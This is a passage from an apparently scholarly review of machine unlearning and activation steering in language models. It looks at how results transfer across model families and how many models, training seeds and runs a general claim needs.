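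The main measure of entanglement was the Variance Entanglement Score. The researchers took 1,024 texts from each subject area and represented each text as a point by averaging its final hidden states. The score compares the spread of the points within each area with the distance between the areas, so it is high when the points are widely spread and the areas overlap. The score fell as masking increased, most sharply between 40% and 60%, and two other distance measures showed the same trend.

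Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model and measured how much the loss on retained text rose for the same amount of forgetting, a 0.4 rise in biology loss. A rise of that size makes each biology token about a third less probable on average. The table compares the most separated models, those with at least 60% masking, with the model with no masking.

| Unlearning method | Damage to retained knowledge | Consistency |
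|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | Models fall into two clear groups |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | The 20% model does as well as the most separated ones |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Error ranges overlap |

Weighted gradient ascent concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, while weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set and pushes the weights away from their old values. RMU's fourfold improvement is small in absolute terms because the method caused very little damage to begin with. None of the methods tried to protect related subjects such as medicine and chemistry. For these subjects, separation again reduced the damage about fourfold with weighted gradient ascent, but the results with RMU showed no clear pattern.

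The experiment shows that changing how a model learns can change how much damage unlearning does, even with the same data and unlearning method. It does not quite show that entanglement is the cause, because, as Wybitul and colleagues point out, their training procedure may have changed other properties too. One of these is where knowledge is stored, since the masking was designed to concentrate biology in a small set of weights. The less entangled models therefore probably also had more localised knowledge, and either difference could explain the improvement. The 20% model is a further complication because it did well with RMU despite being in the more entangled group. A stronger test would separate the subjects' hidden states without confining biology to particular weights.

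Differences in entanglement could also explain why the same unlearning method does more damage in one model family than in another, but these six models share a design and differ only in ways the researchers chose. Nobody has yet shown that Llama and Qwen models differ in entanglement by enough to matter. Researchers could measure the entanglement of the same texts in a range of existing models before any unlearning, then check whether it predicts the damage.

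## Steering methods across model families

Steering does not change a model's weights, but it depends on the model's internal organisation as much as editing does, because later layers must respond to the intervention as intended. Da Silva and colleagues ran the widest direct test of whether this happens across models, applying three steering methods to up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

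### DoLa and a bonus for long answers

DoLa is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It assumes that facts emerge gradually, with later layers raising the probability of the correct answer, though not always enough to make it the most probable. The method therefore favours tokens whose probability has grown the most:

1. Use the logit lens to get token probabilities from the last layer and from a set of earlier ones.
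2. Choose the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.
3. Discard very improbable tokens and score each of the others as log(last-layer probability / earlier-layer probability).
4. Apply a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. The last layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 and Canberra 0.4, while an earlier layer gave them 0.25 and 0.05. Sydney's probability has doubled and Canberra's has grown eightfold, so DoLa picks Canberra.

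The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, it reported that DoLa raised Llama 7B's MC2 score, the share of probability the model puts on true answers, from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the calculation had left out the softmax. With it included, the score was 0.52, so about half of the published gain disappeared.

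The softmax matters because an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. With the softmax, token scores are log-probabilities, which are never above zero, so extra tokens lower the sum. The raw DoLa scores were all positive, which favored longer answers. If each token scores 3, a four-token answer gets 12 and a two-token answer gets 6, regardless of content. In several TruthfulQA questions, the longest answer is the correct one. To check this explanation, the team gave the ordinary model a similar length bonus by making all its token scores positive and adding 20 to each. Its MC2 score rose to 0.615 without DoLa, close to the 0.618 they got for DoLa without the softmax.

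| Model | Baseline MC2 | DoLa without softmax | DoLa with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

All seven of the smaller models in the study seem to gain from DoLa when scored without the softmax. A transfer test that kept this original scoring would therefore have confirmed the finding, even though it mostly does not transfer. Here a faulty metric would have made a failed transfer look like a success, whereas faulty metrics usually come up as a reason why results fail to transfer.

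With correct scoring, only Llama 7B and Pythia gained much. On FACTOR, a second test in which the model must recognise the true continuation of a news text, Llama 7B rose from 58% to 63%, Pythia fell from 51% to 48%, and the other eight models stayed within a point of their baselines. The paper's tables are inconsistent for Qwen 2 7B, whose MC2 falls from 0.58 to 0.51 in the main results but rises from 0.49 to 0.51 in the appendix. The appendix baseline matches one of the DoLa runs on all three TruthfulQA measures, so it is probably a copying error.

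Da Silva and colleagues think the assumption of gradual emergence is wrong. When they applied the logit lens layer by layer, the true and false answers both had low probabilities until the same layer, where both rose sharply. If an earlier layer gives every token about the same probability, dividing by that probability and applying the softmax returns the last layer's prediction. This would explain why DoLa's scores for Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo are almost identical to the baseline. Step 2 makes the problem worse, because the layer that differs most from the last one may well be one whose predictions are still uninformative.

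### Function vectors, task vectors and borrowed settings

Function vectors and task vectors are both meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and researchers add it to the hidden state at a chosen strength. They select the heads by scrambling the examples and measuring how much each head's average output restores the right answer, which is the same logic as causal tracing. A task vector is simpler because it is the hidden state at one layer after a prompt with five examples. Researchers use it to replace the hidden state on the new prompt.

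The team used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. They compared each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples and no vector. If a model scores 72% with the vector and 80% with five examples, the vector has recovered 90% of the five-example accuracy. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that reached each level of recovery.

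| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues based their default settings on the original work on function vectors, which found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. The defaults were 2 or 16 heads for small models, 2 or 64 for large ones, and a strength of 1. They also searched over eight head counts and eight strengths. For both the defaults and the search, they tried every layer and kept the best.

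The jump from 20% to 52% means that on nearly a third of the model-task pairs, function vectors missed the 90% mark only because the settings came from another model. On the capital cities task, function vectors had no effect in Mistral-7B v0.3 until they included 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. In GPT-J, two of 448 heads gave almost the full effect on the same task. A researcher who copies GPT-J's settings to Mistral and sees no effect therefore can't conclude much about the method.

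This also undermines the theory behind the method, which is that a few heads carry out the task. In Mistral the task seems to be spread across hundreds of heads, so a search can restore performance without supporting the theory. Translation out of English also needed more heads than most other tasks.

The 52% is probably too optimistic. For a model with 32 layers, the search compares 2,048 combinations, and the team appears to have reported the best one on the same 50 word pairs used to choose it. A score of 50% on 50 pairs has a standard error of 7 points, so some of the winning combinations will have won partly by chance. Choosing the settings on one set of words and testing them on another would give a fairer figure. But the bias strengthens the negative result, since 48% of the pairs failed even with scores inflated this way.

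Task vectors, which have no strength or head count to tune, did better than function vectors with default settings. They worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. The team did not test task vectors on Gemma 2 or OLMo 2 because of software changes, so the two methods were tested on slightly different sets of models. Chat training improved the average results of function vectors but lowered those of task vectors.

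### Three suspected causes

Da Silva and colleagues suggest three reasons why models respond so differently, and they could test only some of them.

One possible explanation is two-stage pretraining. Many recent models go through a second round of training on better text at a much lower learning rate, which might make answers emerge abruptly in late layers and stop DoLa from working. The team checked this in OLMo, the only model with public checkpoints from both stages. The pattern was much the same at the end of each stage, and it had already appeared after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage. The second stage therefore did not cause it in OLMo, though it might in other models.

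They also compared the models' architectures, including layer and head counts, vocabulary size, attention type and context length. None of these correlated with how well steering worked. This is only weak evidence that architecture doesn't matter, because the families differ in many ways at once, and a feature that matters only in combination with another would not stand out. A controlled test would need models that differ in only one feature, like the six Wikipedia models used to study entanglement.

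Gemma 2 9B was the exception. According to the logit lens, its early layers already give one token a probability of nearly 1. The team connects this to knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the output of a larger one. But Gemma 2 has other unusual features, such as the extra normalisation layer that may have caused AlphaEdit to fail.

The last suggestion, that the amount, quality and style of the training data cause the difference, is speculation. Outsiders can hardly test it because most developers do not publish their training data.

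### Steering that works only on average

Steering also works unevenly within a single model. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested a common method, contrastive activation addition, on Llama-2-7B-chat. To steer towards honesty, for example, the researchers took questions such as "Is the sky often blue?" and recorded the activations at layer 13, once with the honest answer attached and once with the dishonest one. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations.

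One study made steering vectors for 36 behaviours from 250 questions each and tested them on 500 others. For each test question, it measured how much the vector increased the score of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one. The average effect was positive, but the vector pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. An unrelated vector might also push the model the wrong way on about half the questions, so for the worst behaviours the direction of the push was no better than chance. The measure counts even tiny pushes, so a wrong push does not necessarily change the answer.

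The team also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors worked about equally well, even though they often pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A vector that makes a model more honest is therefore not necessarily *the* honesty direction in that model.

Two geometric properties predicted which behaviours were easy to steer. The first is directional agreement. Each training question gives one difference between activations, and agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector. Consider two behaviours with two questions each:

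- The differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and their agreement with it is 0.98.
- The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) also average to (1, 0), but their agreement with it is only 0.45.

Both behaviours get the same steering vector, but it describes the second one badly.

The second property is how well the vector's direction separates activations for wanted answers from those for unwanted answers. If μ is the mean position of each group along that direction and σ² its variance, then

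d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

If two groups have means of 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when both have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 1 when both have a standard deviation of 2, because the groups then overlap heavily. Higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger effects and fewer pushes in the wrong direction.

In a master's thesis that extends this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) confirmed that the correlations are statistically significant across the 36 behaviours. Braun also found that vectors for easily steered behaviours stabilise after fewer training examples. This is hardly independent evidence, because an average stabilises faster when the values being averaged agree. Agreement and d′ are also correlated with each other, so they may be two measures of one property.

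### Whether the predictors hold across families

All of Braun's evidence comes from one layer of one model released in 2023. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested a different predictor on several model families. Billa's predictor, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens, applied at a given layer, already ranks the correct next token first. It should predict steering success because the vector added to the hidden state eventually passes through the same output matrix that the logit lens uses. If the matrix turns the vector into a high score for "Paris", adding the vector makes "Paris" more likely.

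Billa built 24 usable sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, and steered five models from the Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The peak accessibility of a concept predicted how far steering could raise the target's probability, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a particular continent raised its probability by 0.77, but steering had little effect on concepts with a peak accessibility below 0.05, such as whether a number is odd or even.

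Accessibility in one model also predicted the effect of steering in another, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.88 across all the pairs tested. The correlation was 0.88 between accessibility in Gemma-2-2B and the effect of steering in Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher could screen concepts on a small model from another family.

Some of this success comes from easy cases, because concepts that are never accessible can rarely be steered, and including them raises the correlation. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed at 0.84 or more in the other three models. In an earlier attempt with a more varied set of five prompt types, such as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18 and not significant. All the tests also used single-token answers, a much narrower task than steering a model's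 honesty over a whole conversation.

Steering also failed in individual cases. Gender had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the probability already being about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. But it could still have risen by about 0.6, so something else must have limited the effect.

Billa's results also show that separability alone can't identify which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier could tell the relevant activations apart with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. Separability may still help to identify steerable behaviours once researchers have found a good layer. Researchers usually steer at a middle layer, but this doesn't always work. To make a model say Paris instead of London, Billa had to steer at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B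 and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, and the middle layer had no effect in either. For refusals in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the middle layer worked.

Some evidence suggests that steerability depends on the task as much as on the model. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the behaviours easiest to steer in Llama 2 were largely the same in a Qwen model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma 3 12B. The vectors were meant to make the model acknowledge a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and their effect depended mainly on the test questions. Vectors from every training dataset worked on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, even when they had no effect on the dataset they came from. A poor result on one dataset may therefore be due more to its questions than to the vector.

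The ranking of concepts seems to transfer fairly well across models, at least for simple completions, but the right layer and strength do not. A high rank correlation also does not measure the size of the effect. No one seems to have checked directional agreement or d′ over a range of families, although this would take little more than repeating Braun's experiment on other models.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

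A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, such as baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers can steer the model by strengthening one. This method is attractive because researchers don't need to collect examples of each concept.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with others on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response. A judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best,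 and sparse autoencoders did worse than even the difference of means.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that Wu and colleagues had picked the wrong features. Some features detect a topic in the input but have little influence on the output. When Arad and colleagues turned up a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over, but when they turned up a feature for hair, it wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. They therefore gave each feature an output score, which is high if turning up the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," makes the feature's own tokens much more likely, and dropped features with low scores. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B at two layers.

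| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, strictest filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

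Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter is responsible for only part of it. At layer 31, their score was 0.387 before any filtering, so three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 must come from other differences between the two set-ups. The filter also removes concepts from the average if their feature fails the test, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all 500 concepts. The result shows that sparse autoencoders steer well for concepts that have a suitable feature, but it doesn't give users a way to steer the others.

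Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected instead that sparse autoencoders had scored poorly because of the labels. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several of the forums, the features then scored close to Wu and colleagues' figure for LoRA, though still below prompting. But they did not rerun LoRA on the new labels, which were probably easier, since prompting improved with them too. They also found that the output score, which was central to the earlier reply, made only a modest difference. Both teams think the original score for sparse autoencoders was too low, but they disagree about why.

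Methods that train a vector have since caught up with prompting on this benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that A-PSR, which imitates a prompt's effect on the activations and varies its strength from token to token, beat prompting on both Gemma 2 models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) then compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but caused more side effects. No method that steers activations achieved a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more overall damage.

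A-PSR's lead over prompting therefore failed a robustness check. But that result depends on weighting eleven kinds of side effect equally, and someone who needs a very strong effect might accept the side effects. When the team gave Gemma 2 2B instructions in four other languages, prompting kept all of its overall gain, A-PSR kept 92%, and the difference-of-means method kept 46%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Gemma 2, largely because Google has published ready-made sparse autoencoders for it. This is a concern because Gemma 2 9B's internal behaviour was abnormal compared with the other models in Da Silva and colleagues' study. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) offers a little evidence from the Qwen family. Selecting features by their effect on the model's confidence improved steering in Qwen 2.5 3B and both Gemma models, and Qwen had the highest final score.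 This suggests that careful feature selection helps in more than one family, but the ranking of sparse autoencoders against prompting and LoRA has been shown only in Gemma 2.

### Newer and larger models

Several 2026 studies still rely on old models. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark meant to reflect real deployment, uses three Llama 2 models, two first-generation Gemmas and Qwen 2.5 7B. *Steer Like the LLM* includes results for an earlier steering method on four models from 2023 and 2024. The method raised the instruction-following rate by 17 to 20 percentage points in Phi-3-mini and the two Gemma 2 models, but by only 7 in Mistral-7B.

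*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) covers more recent ground, with seven models from five families. The researchers trained special tokens that each stand for one behaviour, and tested them in combinations the model had not seen in training. They conclude that Llama 3 is much less steerable than Qwen 3, citing success rates of 39.5% and 76.9% for the 8-billion-parameter versions. The paper's table suggests that these figures are not comparable, because the first is for three behaviours at once and the second for two:

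| Model | Two behaviours (%) | Three behaviours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Llama3-3B | 69.3 | 33.9 |

With two behaviours, the gap is 10 points between the larger models and disappears between the smaller ones. With three, it is 20 points or more. On Llama3-8B, written instructions scored 40.2%, only slightly better than the tokens, so the model may be poor at combining three behaviours regardless of how it is prompted.

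Evidence from much larger models is sparse. Billa cites work by Anthropic researchers, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and found side effects that depended on the model's geometry. One method, StTP, relies on a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. In this model, ordinary neutral text falls on the dishonest side, so StTP kept correcting text that didn't need it, and the MMLU score dropped by 16 points. A related method, StMP, stayed within about 3 points of the baseline. StTP did little harm when the researchers used it to make the same model more compassionate.

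## How many models, sizes and random seeds a claim needs

Studies of editing, unlearning and steering usually measure their uncertainty over test questions or repeated runs, then draw conclusions about language models in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), a paper about GPT-4, warns against a similar mistake, which Herbert Clark described in 1973. Suppose one experimenter finds that people do better on a set of nouns than on a set of verbs, and another finds the opposite with different words. Each has tested particular words but drawn a conclusion about all nouns and verbs. Recruiting more participants would not help, because they would all see the same words. In research on interventions, the models correspond to the words, so adding test questions or runs on the same models would not help either.

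### Ten runs from one trained model

The problem arises even within a single model design, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different weights. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this training seed from the unlearning seed, which determines random choices during unlearning, such as the order of the data. Researchers commonly run an unlearning method three to ten times, all from the same trained model.

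Let Zᵢⱼ be the score after training with seed i and unlearning with seed j. It has three parts:

Zᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all seeds, aᵢ is how far the typical score of trained model i lies from that average, and bᵢⱼ is the deviation of one unlearning run. The variance of a is σ²_train and the variance of b is σ²_unlearn. Now take I trained models and J unlearning runs from each:

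1. Average the J runs from one model. They all share aᵢ, so averaging leaves it untouched, while the variance of the b part shrinks to σ²_unlearn / J.
2. Average over the I models. They are independent, so the total variance falls by a factor of I.

The result is

variance of the mean = (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

With only one trained model (I = 1), the variance of the estimate never falls below σ²_train, the variance between training runs, however many unlearning runs the researchers add. Some unlearning methods are deterministic, so repeating them on one model gives the same number every time.

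Lanyon and colleagues estimated both parts by training a small image classifier, ResNet-18, with 75 seeds and running each unlearning method ten times from every copy. The classifier had to forget one class of photograph, or one subclass within a broader class. The table shows standard deviations, calculated from their average variances, in percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten images.

| Method | Class, training seed | Class, unlearning seed | Subclass, training seed | Subclass, unlearning seed |
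|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

For UNSIR on whole classes, ten unlearning runs from one trained model give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten models gives 2.5. But for Random Labels on subclasses, the unlearning seed matters more than the training seed, so researchers need to vary both at least once to learn which matters more.

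The largest figure in the table, for SSD (selective synaptic dampening), is the least trustworthy. SSD shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The original code averaged gradients over a batch of images before squaring them, when it should have squared them first, so the result depended on how the data were shuffled. Correcting this made the method deterministic. Lanyon and colleagues say the correction also made SSD more stable across training seeds. This is true of accuracy on the remaining classes, but on the forgotten class the standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 21.3 points. The team kept the settings chosen for the old code, so the instability may be due to poor tuning.

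Precise estimates can require a great many models. To pin down UNSIR's average accuracy on a forgotten class to within one point either way, with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 184 trained models with three unlearning runs each. Bad Teacher would need about 12. Since training costs more than unlearning, a few runs per model can still be worthwhile. The best number is roughly

J = √((σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning))

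If the two variances are equal and training takes five times as much compute as unlearning and testing, J is √5, which rounds up to 3. The remaining compute should go to training more models.

Training seeds can affect rankings too. *Unmerge* (2026), which also tests image classifiers, repeated a comparison with three initialisation seeds, and two of the older methods swapped places in the ranking. One of the paper's own methods averaged 0.937, and a rival, SalUn, averaged 0.926. But SalUn's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.036, so the standard error of its average is about 0.02, nearly twice the gap between the two methods.

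### Training seeds in language models

There is much less evidence for language models. In an appendix, Lanyon and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct about the fictional authors in TOFU with five different training seeds, then tried to make each copy forget 1% of those authors. With gradient ascent, the copies' scores for both forgetting and general ability spanned nearly the full range.

The experiment ran unlearning only once per copy, so it can't show how much of the spread comes from the training seed. The forgetting score is a p-value from a test of whether the unlearned model's outputs differ from the retain model's. If unlearning worked perfectly, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a wide spread in it doesn't necessarily mean the results are unstable, though this doesn't explain the spread in general ability.

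Training one copy took about ten minutes, so training time is little reason to use only one training seed on TOFU. However, these copies all start from the same pretrained Llama and differ only in the short training run that taught them about the invented authors. On WMDP, the knowledge comes from pretraining, so a new training seed would require pretraining the whole model again, which few researchers can afford.

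The number of unlearning steps may also affect how much results vary across seeds. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then steadily widened, which suggests that small initial differences grow as unlearning proceeds. A method could therefore seem more reproducible just because the researchers stopped it early.

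Recent papers still rely on repeated unlearning runs. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) used three unlearning seeds on each of two models and concluded from the small standard deviations that the results were a property of the method. But all three runs on a model start from the same weights, so their agreement cannot support that conclusion. On TOFU, the retain-set score was 0.79 for one model and 0.86 for the other, a gap several times larger than either standard deviation. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports that, averaged over three seeds, its method lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. This is good evidence about Llama-3-70B, but the paper uses this one model to argue that the method works at large scale.

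### Adding a term for the model

The formula from Lanyon and colleagues covers a single model design. It can be extended, though they do not do this themselves, by adding a variance σ²_model for differences between models. With K models, I training seeds per model and J unlearning runs per seed, it becomes

variance of the mean = (σ²_model + σ²_train / I + σ²_unlearn / (I × J)) / K

Suppose the standard deviations are 15 points between models, 5 between training seeds and 3 between unlearning seeds. These numbers are invented, but 15 points between models is not unreasonably high. AlphaEdit's efficacy after 2,000 edits had a standard deviation of about 24 points across the eight models that Suresh and Hariharan tested.

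| Design | Unlearning runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one training seed, ten runs | 10 | 15.8 |
| One model, ten training seeds, one run each | 10 | 15.1 |
| Six models, one run each | 6 | 6.6 |
| Six models, ten runs each | 60 | 6.5 |
| Twenty models, one run each | 20 | 3.6 |

One run on each of six models is far more informative than ten runs on one model, and repeating each of the six runs ten times adds almost nothing. A researcher who tests only one model also can't see from the data how much results vary between models. The ten runs differ by only about 3 points, which gives a standard error of 3/√10, or about 0.9 points. That figure is right for a claim about that particular trained model, but about 17 times too small for a claim about models in general.

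An average can hide the pattern that matters most. AlphaEdit worked well on six of the eight models and failed on two, so its average efficacy of 85% describes none of the failures and few of the successes. For a method like this, it is more useful to count successes. If the method works on a share p of all models, three models drawn at random will all succeed with probability p³. This probability is 5% when p is 0.37. Three successes out of three therefore support only the claim that the method works on more than 37% of models, with 95% confidence. For n successes out of n, the bound is 0.05 to the power 1/n:

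| Successes, with no failures | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

AlphaEdit succeeded on its three original models but on only three of the five added later. If a method worked on 60% of models, it would succeed on all three randomly chosen models 22% of the time (0.6³), so the original result would not be surprising.

Related models count for less than independent ones. If n models come in families of m, and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

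n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Twelve models from three families of four, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth 12/2.8, or about 4.3. The 36 models in the large steering study come from 14 families, so if relatives always behaved alike they would count as 14. The comparison by Luo and colleagues shrinks in the same way, because five of their 13 models belong to the Qwen line or build on it. These are three Qwen 3 models, QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B.

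Researchers can also estimate the variance between models directly. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven language models across languages and benchmarks, does this with a crossed random-effects model, which psycholinguists adopted for the problem with nouns and verbs. But the estimate is imprecise when there are few models. With three models and normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between models, σ_model, runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

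### Models are chosen, not drawn

Researchers choose models that are popular, fit on their hardware, work with their toolkit and appeared in earlier papers, rather than drawing them at random. They could not draw at random from all language models anyway, because no complete list exists and many of the models readers care about have not been built yet. Strictly speaking, the 37% bound therefore does not apply to any real study, and σ²_model is not well defined until someone specifies which models it covers.

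This objection does not affect the argument about repeated runs, which does not depend on random sampling. However the models were chosen, ten runs on GPT-J share GPT-J's peculiarities, and a clear failure on one model refutes a claim about all models. The objection does affect the 37% bound. Researchers usually tune a method on the models they report, which makes success more likely on those models than on others, so the bound is probably too high for most papers with three successes.

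Choosing models deliberately can also be better than choosing them at random. If researchers suspect that extra normalisation makes an editing formula fail, they can test models with and without it. When they understand a failure, they may not need a large sample. For example, anyone can now check a new model for the start marker that protected Llama 2 from ROME's harmful edits. Most failures to transfer are still unexplained, and for those the number of models tested remains the best guide.

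### Whether larger models are harder to change

Claims about the effect of model size are especially vulnerable to small samples, since a study usually tests only one model at each size. Two recent studies of unlearning seem to disagree about this effect.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Some biographies appeared ten times as often as others. They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, after which the models answered questions about the other half with about 80% accuracy. They then applied unlearning to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer, and tested the models with both questions and unfinished biographies.

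In the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20%. The model could still complete the biographies, scoring about 20 points higher for people it had read about often. With gradient ascent, larger models suppressed answers to the questions better but kept more of the biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that fully erasing information becomes harder as models grow. Their experiment on OLMo-7B, which used real facts, confirms that frequent facts are harder to remove but does not test the effect of size.

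Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, studied four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They taught each model about the TOFU authors and applied two unlearning methods, SimNPO and their own MASC. To measure the effect of size, they fitted the curve

score = C × Nᵅ

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An exponent α of zero means that size makes no difference. For word overlap with the forgotten answers, the exponents lay between −0.04 and 0.02, and the curves fitted poorly. For performance on retained knowledge they were about 0.15, and the curves fitted well. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised this score by about half, from around 0.41 to 0.61. The team concludes that size mainly improves retention and leaves forgetting about the same.

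Both parts of this conclusion need a better baseline, because the curve uses each model's score after unlearning rather than the share of its earlier score that it kept. Larger models had memorised the training answers much better before unlearning, so they may have retained more knowledge afterwards simply because they had learned more.

After unlearning, word overlap on the forget set was about 0.4 at every model size. But before learning anything about TOFU's authors, the smallest model had scored 0.20 and the largest 0.43. Compared with those scores, the smallest model still shows a clear trace of the training and the largest shows none. Some of this trace may come from the style of TOFU's answers rather than the facts, since the models learned both together. A retain model at each size would show how much overlap to expect without the facts.

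The two studies may not disagree. Di Gennaro and colleagues asked the original questions and reworded versions of them, but had no test like the unfinished biographies, so they could not have seen the effect that Krishnan and colleagues found. The size ranges also do not overlap, since the largest GPT-2 model is less than half the size of the smallest Qwen model. Both teams may even have observed the same thing. If larger models change less outside the exact material that training targets, this would protect both retained knowledge and other routes to the forgotten facts. Researchers could check this by teaching the Qwen2.5 models the biographies, applying unlearning only to the questions, and then running both tests.

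Other studies make a general rule about size look unlikely. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used three of the same Qwen2.5 sizes but removed knowledge about real people, such as Stephen King. Larger models were harder to make forget, while general ability stayed stable at every size. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) compared two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, which processes images as well as text, and found that the larger one retained more but forgot less. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found the opposite in Qwen3-VL, another image-and-text model. The 8-billion-parameter version forgot more than the 4-billion-parameter version, but its accuracy on retained people was only 64%, compared with 94% for the smaller model.

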